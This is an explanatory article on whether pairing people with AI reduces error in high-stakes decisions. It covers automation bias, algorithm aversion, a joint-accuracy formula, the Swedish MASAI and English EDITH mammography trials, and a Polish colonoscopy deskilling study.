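# Using AI to reduce human error in high-stakes decisions: the case for and against deciding together

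## Kinds of human error and ways to add a machine

A high-stakes decision is a decision about a person that is hard to undo and can take away life, health, liberty, family or livelihood. Radiologists make such decisions when they clear scans, judges when they jail defendants before trial, and military officers when they approve strikes. Hospitals, courts, welfare agencies and armies have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) in these decisions, usually as software that produces a label, score or recommendation for each case. A decision is joint when both a person and an AI system contribute to it, whoever makes the final choice. Supporters expect joint decisions to contain fewer mistakes than those people make alone. Whether they do depends a good deal on which mistakes people were making and the stage at which AI is added.

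### Errors about the facts and errors about what they call for

A perceptual error is a mistake about the facts, as when a radiologist misses a tumour or a soldier takes a civilian for a fighter. A normative error is a mistake about what the facts call for. A judge who has every fact right still makes one if he misapplies the sentencing rule or if the defendant's accent sways him. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, similarly distinguish practical failures, which come from bad information, faulty analysis or poor training, from moral failures, which they trace to stress, flaws of character, weak leadership and indiscipline. The two distinctions differ slightly, because an official who misreads a rule in good faith makes a normative error without any moral failing.

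Later facts can often settle whether someone made a perceptual error, as when a biopsy comes back or investigators identify the dead. A false positive is acting against someone when it was not needed, and a false negative is failing to act when it was. One kind of error tends to be recorded less completely than the other. For example, if a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out whether he would have come back for trial.

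Later events don't settle normative questions in the same way. Settling them takes an agreed standard, which professionals do not always have. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), a paper on software that grades AI-written clinical notes, gives two examples. If clinicians disagree about whether a note preserved the instruction about emergency care, one of them is mistaken, but they can have defensible reasons to disagree about whether a note is complete enough. The same paper cites an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts. They reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's judgments were treated as correct. Any claim that a machine reduces normative error likewise depends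 on the standard chosen.

Many real decisions involve both questions. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to a UK Parliament committee, the international relations professor Enemark separates sensing an object with the size and shape of a rifle from judging who is carrying it and why. Software may do well at the sensing, but Enemark argues that the judging needs an understanding of context that computation cannot supply.

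### Bias and noise

Errors of either kind can take the form of bias or noise. Bias is consistent error in one direction, as when judges regularly sentence too harshly for a certain type of crime. Noise is unwanted variation in how different people, or one person on different days, decide similar cases. The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* quotes the psychologist, who wrote a book on the subject with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, calling it "the variability where you don't want it". Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* points out that a court system can suffer from both.

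Researchers can measure noise without knowing the right answer. Collins explains the usual method in a blog post. For two people who judged the same case, researchers divide the gap between their answers by the average of the two. If one says $200 and the other $400, the gap is $200, the average is $300 and the score is two-thirds. The noise score for that decision is the average of these scores over all possible pairs.

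Good measurements from courts are rare because no two real cases are identical and busy judges have little reason to think hard about invented ones. *Noise in judicial decision‐making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) avoids both problems by using the Polish judicial exam, in which 232 candidates had 390 minutes to sentence the same defendant from a court file of more than 100 pages. Their careers depended on the result. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, where Uhl is a doctoral student, 54% imposed a suspended prison term, 30% community service, 9% a prison term to be served and 5% a fine. At those rates, two candidates picked at random would choose different types of punishment about 61% of the time. Even candidates who agreed on the type often disagreed on the amount, with prison terms running from a few months to several years. The spread may be narrower among sitting judges,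 who are further into their careers and subject to appeals and the habits of a courthouse. But the candidates had similar levels of experience, so differences in experience don't explain their disagreement.

Doctors' judgments vary too. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) scored diagnoses from experts and from several language models, the kind of AI that produces text, against those of other experts. The experts' scores varied more than any model's, sometimes several times more. This difference is the core of the argument from consistency. A fixed formula has no noise of its own, because it always gives the same output for the same input. The argument's limit is that a biased formula repeats its bias in every case where it is used.

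### Formulas against experts

The case for machines is older than AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a review of 20 studies comparing human and statistical forecasts of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations. The statistical forecasts did better (recounted in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015).

The studies compared two ways of combining information, which Grove and Meehl define in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. With the clinical method, a person considers the data, perhaps discusses the case with colleagues, and reaches a view. With the mechanical method, an equation or fixed rule turns the data into an answer. The data might include test results, life history or an interviewer's ratings, so a person had often made the observations that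 the formula used.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a larger review, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found the mechanical method about 10% more accurate on average than clinical judgment. It was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Grove and Meehl describe the mechanical method as "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one across the same number of studies, so in most of the rest the two methods were closer to equal than to clinical judgment being better.

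That is strong evidence about forecasting, where we can later check who was right, but we can learn little from it about normative error. A formula can estimate how likely a prisoner is to offend again, but it cannot settle how much risk justifies keeping him in prison. These studies also did not test what happens when a person and a formula decide together, which is how institutions have mostly used formulas.

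### Five ways to combine a person and a machine

The main arrangements differ in who judges first and in what happens if the person does nothing.

When the machine is an adviser, it offers a recommendation or a score, and the person weighs it with everything else and decides. Nothing happens until the person acts. A decision to depart from the recommendation is called an override. For military use, French and Lindsay favour a variant in which the software generates options and people choose among them.

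When the machine is the second reader, the person judges the case first and records an answer. The software then processes the same case, and if the two answers differ, the case goes back for another look. The machine can't influence the person's first impression, but a person still has to read every case in full.

In triage, the software sorts all the cases first. People then concentrate on the ones it marks as doubtful or urgent and give the apparently clear ones a lighter check or none. This can save a lot of labour, but if nobody reads the apparently clear cases, nobody will catch a false negative among them.

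In an independent vote, the person and the machine judge the same case without seeing each other's answer, and a rule fixed in advance combines the two answers. Suppose the question is yes or no, the person is right 80% of the time, the machine is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, they will agree on the right answer 72 times, agree on the wrong one twice and disagree 26 times. When they agree, they are right about 97% of the time, and a third judge can decide the cases where they disagree. These figures depend on the mistakes being unrelated, so if both tend to misread the same blurred scans, their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

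The last way to add a machine is to let it decide, with human override. Its output takes effect unless a person steps in, so inaction counts as consent. The person's only remaining role is oversight, meaning the duty and power to watch, question, correct or stop an AI system. Enemark argues that such control is meaningful only where there is time to use it, for instance to check whether the software has correctly tagged a target as legitimate. A machine meant only to advise can also become the decider in practice, without anyone choosing this, if hurried officials always follow its advice.

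### Following the machine too readily

Any of these arrangements that relies on a person to correct the machine works only if that person notices when it is wrong. In the 1990s, a group of psychologists working with NASA began to test this in simulated cockpits. They used the term automation bias for the failure they found, which is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to assume all is well when it gives no alert, despite other evidence.

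*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes the central experiment. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The experimenters told this half that the aid could fail but that the map and gauges never did. Out of 100 events, the aid was correct on 88, gave no prompt for six and gave a wrong directive for the other six.

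Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although they could have seen the mistake by glancing at the gauges or the map. They still scored better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because they gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and only about six fewer on the twelve it did not.

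Most of the obvious remedies failed in a follow-up with 144 students. Adding a second crew member, putting the word "Verify" next to each directive, and telling participants that they must check made no difference to either type of error. Participants who were taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong directives, 2.59 of six compared with 3.84 under the normal training, but they missed just as many events.

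Students earning course credit have little at stake, and a scripted aid is much simpler than modern AI, but professional pilots did no better in one simulation. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that nearly all the pilots in a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco shut down an engine after a false fire message. The same pilots wrote afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, also studied pilots and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, though careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Some also "remembered" confirming signs that had never appeared, which is a reason to be wary of an official's testimony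 that he checked other evidence before agreeing with the computer.

### Rejecting the machine too readily

The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues coined the term after five experiments. In the first, 361 people forecast how well real business-school applicants had later performed. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own, some did both, and some did neither. Each person then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus.

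People who had seen the model at work were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had watched it beat them. Human forecasts contained 15% to 29% more error than the model's in the business-school task, and 90% to 97% more in a second task about airline traffic. People lost confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes, but seeing a person's larger mistakes mostly did not change their confidence in that person.

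Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people preferred algorithmic to human judgement. They also note that other writers often cite the 2015 paper, which studied how people respond after seeing an algorithm err, as a measure of how much people use algorithms in general. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results on how consumers respond to AI and found a mild average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation, that varied a lot with the setting. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes a synthesis of more than 160 studies, which found that people favoured AI only where they thought it more capable than a human and saw no need for personal treatment. They did not favour it for diagnosing skin cancer, even though it was at least as good as people at the task. High-stakes decisions are almost by definition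 about particular people, so some resistance is likely in most of them.

### The arithmetic of advice

A short formula shows how the two failures pull against each other. Take a yes/no decision with the machine as adviser. The machine is right with probability a. When it is right, the person keeps its advice with probability r. When it is wrong, the person rejects the advice with probability c, and because there are only two answers, rejecting the wrong one means giving the right one. The joint decision can therefore come out right in two ways, and its accuracy is

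ar + (1 − a)c.

Suppose the machine is right in 90% of cases (a = 0.90), and the person accepts 95% of its correct answers (r = 0.95) and corrects 30% of its wrong ones (c = 0.30). In 1,000 cases, the machine is right in 900, of which the person accepts 855 and wrongly overrides 45. The machine is wrong in the other 100, and the person corrects 30 of them. Together they make 885 correct decisions, an accuracy of 0.885. This is much better than a person who would score 0.80 alone, but slightly worse than the machine's 0.90 alone.

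The person adds to the machine only if the rescues outnumber the spoiled cases, that is, if (1 − a)c is greater than a(1 − r). Rearranged, the condition is

c/(1 − r) > a/(1 − a).

The left side is the rate at which the person overrides wrong advice divided by the rate at which they override right advice. The right side is the odds that the machine is correct. With a at 0.90, those odds are nine to one, so the person must be more than nine times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. Here the ratio is only six, and with r held at 0.95, c would have to exceed 0.45 to bring it above nine.

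Complementarity means that a joint decision is more accurate than either the person or the machine alone. It becomes harder to achieve as machines improve. With r still at 0.95 and a machine that is right 80% of the time, the joint decision is more accurate than the machine alone if c is above 0.20. If the machine is right 95% of the time, the person must catch more than 95% of its errors. At slightly higher machine accuracy, even catching every error would not make up for the correct advice the person rejects.

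Automation bias lowers c, the share of the machine's errors that people correct, and algorithm aversion lowers r, the share of its correct answers that they accept. Reducing one bias can increase the other. If a hospital urges its doctors to be more sceptical of the machine, and c doubles to 0.60 while r falls to 0.90, joint accuracy falls to 0.87. Information that the machine lacks, such as a symptom nobody entered in the record, helps because it lets a person override the machine selectively.

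The same analysis applies to the simulator results if we count the aid's failure to prompt as advice to do nothing. Then a is 0.88, r is about 0.94 and c is about 0.47. Joint accuracy was 0.887, compared with 0.88 if the students had always followed the aid. Checking the aid against perfectly reliable gauges therefore gained them less than one extra correct response per hundred events. Pooled experiments on joint decisions test whether this pattern holds in other tasks.

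The formula weights all mistakes equally. When a false negative leads to a death and a false positive leads only to a second scan, a person who lowers overall accuracy may still reduce harm, provided their overrides reduce false negatives.

### The claims on each side

Supporters of using machines in these decisions point out that formulas have matched or beaten experts for seventy years, while candidates for judgeships disagree about whether the same man should be fined or imprisoned. Software applies the same rule whatever the day or hour, and it can process more data than a person can, and faster. French and Lindsay report the roboticist Ron Arkin's argument that fear and rage lead soldiers to commit crimes in war that a machine would not. If a joint decision by a person and a machine would spare some of the people whom human error now harms, institutions that refuse it owe those people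 an explanation.

Opponents reply that a decision about a person's life needs someone who can be held responsible for it. Enemark insists that blame must also be fair, so an operator who could neither understand the system nor intervene cannot be blamed for a harm. If nobody else can fairly be held responsible either, there is a responsibility gap. French and Lindsay worry that people who stop making hard judgements, including moral ones, will lose the ability to make them and then the confidence to challenge the machine. Uncritical trust can also turn a safeguard into a formality. Opponents do not accept the promised accuracy without evidence, either. The Australian Army Research Centre notes that people assume AI labels on a battlefield screen will reduce error and improve ethical decisions, but that little empirical evidence supports this assumption.

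## Breast screening in Sweden: AI and the reading of mammograms

Radiologists in breast screening programmes look for cancer in mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), mostly of women with no symptoms. They either clear a woman until her next appointment or recall her for further tests. Their mistakes are mainly perceptual, and later biopsies and cancer registries reveal many of them, so researchers can count errors much more accurately here than in most high-stakes decisions.

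Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each woman's images. Yao and Chae (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that this doubles the labour even though the great majority of examinations are negative. Radiologists are scarce in many countries, and even two of them miss some cancers. AI might therefore help by finding more cancers, reducing the number of readings, or both.

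### One reader or two

The main test of this idea is MASAI, a Swedish trial that Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. About nine in ten women therefore had their scans read by one radiologist instead of the usual two.

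Radiologists could see the score from the start. At scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas on the image and gave each a risk number. These marks were hidden by default, and radiologists were instructed to switch them on at the end of the reading. The design combined triage with something close to a second reader, since the radiologist looked at the image first without the marks and then with them.

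The radiologists decided whom to recall. They could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists reassessed it and decided together. The software had the most influence over the 1% of examinations with the highest scores, because the researchers told radiologists to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

### What the trial found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to this procedure or to ordinary double reading without AI. The analysis excludes 19 of them. The women did not know which group they were in, but the sixteen radiologists did. Hernström and colleagues reported workload and cancer detection in 2025. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported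 mammography screening with standard double reading*.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings, and its radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 in the other group. They recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, so the number of false positives hardly changed (772 against 765).

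A programme could save even more labour by letting software clear low-risk examinations alone. Yao and Chae describe a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations, in which sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. MASAI saved less reading because a person still looked at every scan.

A higher detection rate does not prove that radiologists missed fewer dangerous cancers. A programme can also raise its detection rate by finding slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm, and women then have treatment they did not need. Missed cancers are hard to count directly because women with clear results do not have biopsies, so these cancers are discovered only when the disease appears later.

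For this reason the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last one. Radiologists overlooked some of these cancers on the mammogram, while others grew quickly afterwards. Random assignment should spread the fast-growing cancers about equally between the two groups, so a large difference in interval cancers would point to a difference in how well the radiologists read the mammograms.

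Sensitivity and specificity both depend on this count. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening catches, with interval cancers counted as misses. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, which gives sensitivities of 338/(338 + 82) = 80.5% and 262/(262 + 93) = 73.8%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening clears.

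MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new procedure is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The researchers chose a margin of 20%. To pass, the AI group's interval cancer rate had to be less than 1.2 times the other group's across the whole 95% confidence interval. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI group passed, though the upper end was just under the limit.

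The confidence interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% lower rate as a reduction that AI produced, but chance could easily explain the gap. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports the difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a plausible range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or at stage T2 and above, which generally means larger than two centimetres (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues present these figures only as description.

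The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant but is not straightforward to interpret. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, yet only about 11 fewer cancers were found afterwards. If most of the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, those two numbers should be much closer. Chance may have put somewhat more cancers in the AI group. If it did not, most of the extra cancers would have caused no symptoms before a later screening round, and a few might never have done harm.

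The types of cancer are fairly reassuring on this last point. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and the number of lowest-grade in situ cancers did not increase. But Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that none of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

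The trial also had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it cannot show that radiologists and AI do better together than either does alone. It shows only that one radiologist with AI, plus a second radiologist for the riskiest tenth of scans, did at least as well as two radiologists without AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Miranda Gómez adds that the trial was limited to one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine, and radiologists with moderate to high experience.

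PRAIM, a larger German study that Eisemann and colleagues published in 2025, helps a little with the first two of these. It used a different AI product and also found more cancers with AI without more recalls. But radiologists chose whether to use the AI, so the examinations with and without it may have differed in ways that statistical adjustment did not remove. MASAI is therefore much better evidence of cause and effect.

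### What radiologists do with a wrong suggestion

A good overall result can hide the harm done when AI misleads a radiologist. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied that harm directly in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by deliberately giving radiologists wrong suggestions.

Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors choose the next step in a woman's care. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

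When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among the moderately experienced, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice but had only five people.

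Since 70% of the suggestions in the test set were right, someone who copied every one would have scored 70%. The percentages above combine to about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists and 71% for the very experienced, so even the best group did barely better than copying, much like the students in the NASA simulator.

These figures don't measure how often AI misleads radiologists in a clinic. Sánchez notes that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The percentages also compare readings made with correct suggestions to readings made with wrong ones, and neither to unaided readings, so the drop combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. A wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer, because neighbouring categories can lead to the same next step.

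AI can also mislead readers by failing to flag a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they read alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small, and its researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but missing a cancer matters more in screening than assigning a wrong category, because the woman goes home undiagnosed.

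### Why the trial went better than the experiment

The studies differ most obviously in how often the AI was wrong. Suppose radiologists give a wrong rating on 80% of wrong suggestions, as the inexperienced group did. A system that errs in 30% of cases then leads to 240 such ratings per 1,000 cases, and one that errs in 2% leads to 16. A lower error rate would therefore reduce the total harm even if radiologists were just as trusting. Neither study varied the error rate, so whether radiologists also become more trusting when errors are rare is conjecture.

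The error rate can't be the whole explanation, though, because a system can be right about almost every woman and still miss many cancers. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, used a commercial AI system whose threshold for flagging a scan matched the specificity of an average radiologist. On its own it flagged 261 of 379 cancers, or 69%. Some of the others may not have been visible yet, since the researchers counted any cancer diagnosed within two years. Still, a radiologist who took the absence of a flag as reassurance would be falsely reassured about many of the women with cancer.

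A second explanation is that MASAI arranged its readers more safely. It kept two radiologists for the riskiest scans and held back the AI's marks until the end of the reading, whereas in the experiment each radiologist's rating stood alone. The study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues partly tests this, because its three radiologists used full double reading and consensus discussions. They read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with it.

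Adding AI lowered the radiologists' sensitivity from 81% to 75% and raised their specificity from 67% to 86%. They detected 16 cancers they had previously missed but missed 39 they had previously detected, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 53 healthy women instead of 124. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues conclude that the AI shifted the radiologists towards its own balance between missed cancers and unnecessary recalls. Double reading did not prevent this shift, at least in a study with three radiologists and an unusually high share of cancers.

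The timing of the AI's marks may matter more than the number of readers. These radiologists could see the AI's scores and marks while they made their assessments, but in MASAI they were supposed to study the image before seeing the marks. It seems plausible that forming a view first makes a person harder to mislead. But MASAI used the same timing for everyone in the AI group, so its results can't show whether the delay helped. Its radiologists also saw the overall risk score from the beginning.

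The third candidate is the consensus meeting that reviews cases before recall. It can stop a false alarm before it reaches the woman, but it cannot catch a cancer that no reader has referred to it. In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, readers flagged 318 cancers without AI and 295 with it, and the meeting then dismissed 11 cancers in each round. The net loss of 23 therefore occurred during the individual readings.

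The meeting in that study also did little to reduce false alarms, clearing only 2 of the 126 healthy women flagged without AI and 4 of the 57 flagged with it. When radiologists originally screened the same women years earlier, their meeting cleared 11 of the 17 healthy women flagged, so meetings may work better in ordinary practice. Consensus meetings may have helped keep false positives level in MASAI, but both groups had access to them, so the trial cannot isolate their effect.

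The evidence that experience protects against wrong AI suggestions is more direct than the evidence for any of these safeguards. All but two of MASAI's sixteen radiologists had read screening mammograms for more than five years, and in the Dratsch experiment the most experienced group resisted wrong suggestions best. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans with nine readers, found a stronger effect of experience. False AI marks on scans without an aneurysm reduced the share that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. The Dratsch experiment and the aneurysm study were both small. Experience is also a partial protection at best, since even the most experienced readers in the Dratsch experiment chose the wrong category more than half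 the time when the suggestion was wrong.

Despite the good result in MASAI, its radiologists may sometimes have trusted the software too much. Without a reassuring score, a radiologist may have caught some of the 82 or so interval cancers in the AI group. The trial shows that any such misses were too few to make the interval cancer rate unacceptably worse.

### The English trial

A trial that began recruiting in England in November 2026 will compare two ways of adding AI. The trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), will cost £10 million and include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Zhang (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that the trial started in Cambridgeshire and that the NHS will change its procedure only if AI-assisted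 reading proves as safe and effective as the current method.

The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), describes three groups. In the first, two people read every mammogram, as now. In the second, one person reads each mammogram and AI replaces the second reader. In the third, AI sorts the mammograms first, then one person reads those with a low likelihood of cancer and two people read the rest. All readers in this group know what the AI found. When readers disagree about a recall, one or more human experts make the final decision. In the third group, cases with a very high AI score always go to these experts.

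The researchers randomly assign whole clinic days to one of the three groups. They also randomly assign one AI product to each of about 30 screening centres, so EDITH should show whether the Swedish result depends on Transpara. The two main outcomes are cancer detection and recall. The researchers will treat one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women as worthwhile, and will accept no more than two extra recalls per 1,000.

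We can also learn more from EDITH than from MASAI about how to arrange readers. The first reader in the second group judges without seeing the AI's answer, while every reader in the third group sees it. If the second group did clearly better, that would fit the idea that people should judge before they see the AI's answer, but it would not prove it, because the groups also differ in how many people read each scan. According to the registry entry, the plan is to compare each AI group with ordinary double reading, not with the other AI group.

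The researchers will also examine how reading performance varies with experience, time on task and the length of a batch of scans, which is relevant to vigilance. They do not plan to deliberately show radiologists wrong AI suggestions, so EDITH will provide only indirect evidence about over-trust. Its listed outcomes do not include whether radiologists lose skill at reading unaided. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

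The evidence on missed cancers will take longest because the interval cancer figures require three years of follow-up. If the last women join in November 2028 as planned, that follow-up will run until late 2031. The main analysis will come before these figures.

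## Colonoscopy in Poland: whether doctors lose skill

The mammography trials did not test how well radiologists who are used to AI read mammograms without it. This matters because software sometimes breaks down, and doctors may move to hospitals without it. Deskilling is the loss of a skill by people who leave part of their work to a machine. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians worried about losing skills this way. The best-known evidence that this happens comes from a study of colonoscopy in Poland.

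### What the software adds

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while drawing the tube back out. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes any they find. Detection software analyses the live video and alerts the doctor to possible growths, usually by marking them on the screen. The doctor decides whether each mark is right. The software can only mark what the camera shows, so the doctor still needs the skill to steer the camera and expose the whole lining.

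Nobody knows how many adenomas a doctor has missed, so clinics measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, cite research linking each extra percentage point in this rate to 3% fewer interval cancers. The rate is crude, though, because a colonoscopy that finds one tiny adenoma counts the same as one that finds five large ones.

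Most randomised trials show a benefit from AI. Shinozaki and colleagues pooled 48 of them, with 38,986 patients, and found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about 5 to 10 percentage points, depending on the product. With ENDO-AID, the product in the Polish study, a clinic that finds adenomas in 25% of patients could expect to find them in about 31.5%, or one more patient for every 16 examined.

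The gain is smaller in some settings. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a German trial with ten experienced doctors, found detection rates of 34.5% with AI and 32.9% without, a difference that chance could explain. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, found a significant increase only among patients with a positive stool test, and it came from very small adenomas.

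Finding more small adenomas may not prevent many cancers. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, notes that no randomised trial has yet shown fewer bowel cancers or deaths with AI, and that doctors who use it remove roughly 11% to 39% more growths that do not lead to cancer. *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026) describes a large analysis of US records in which interval cancers were nearly half as common with AI as under earlier practice. That is encouraging, but other changes between the two periods may have contributed to the difference.

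### What happened in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced ENDO-AID in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. From then on, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. They looked back at diagnostic colonoscopies from about three months before the introduction and three months after it. They left out the first 100 after the introduction at each centre to give doctors time to get used to the AI.

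The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. The main comparison was between examinations done without AI in the two periods.

| | Examinations | With at least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

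Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, but the true fall could be small or very large. The rate fell at all four centres. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the doctors seem mainly to have missed more of the less dangerous growths, although advanced ones were too rare for a firm conclusion.

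In comments that The Hospitalist published, the researchers said the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". They suspect that doctors who get used to prompts become less focused without them. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, which would fit a habit of waiting for the software to mark something.

### Other explanations for the fall

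The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that doctors may have found less because the extra work left them tired or hurried. Budzyń and colleagues accept that the increase could have distorted the result. They attribute the increase mainly to the suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. Since the study counted only diagnostic examinations, the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the number of colonoscopies in the study. But the patients from the waiting lists may also have differed from those the doctors saw earlier.

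The recorded differences between the patients could have either raised or lowered the later detection rate. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, but its median age was 59 instead of 62, and adenomas become more common with age. Budzyń and colleagues reply that the fall remained after they adjusted for age and sex. Their adjustment divided patients only into those under 60 and those 60 or over, which is coarse given that doctors found adenomas in 14.8% of the younger group and 35.6% of the older one. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks patient differences probably still distort the result somewhat. She adds that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

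The fall could also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility too. Tracking similar centres that never received AI over the same months would have helped with all of these problems, because using AI could not have caused any fall there.

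The speed of the change is also hard to interpret. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for unrelated reasons. But Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of practice could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead. The patient is no better off either way, but a habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

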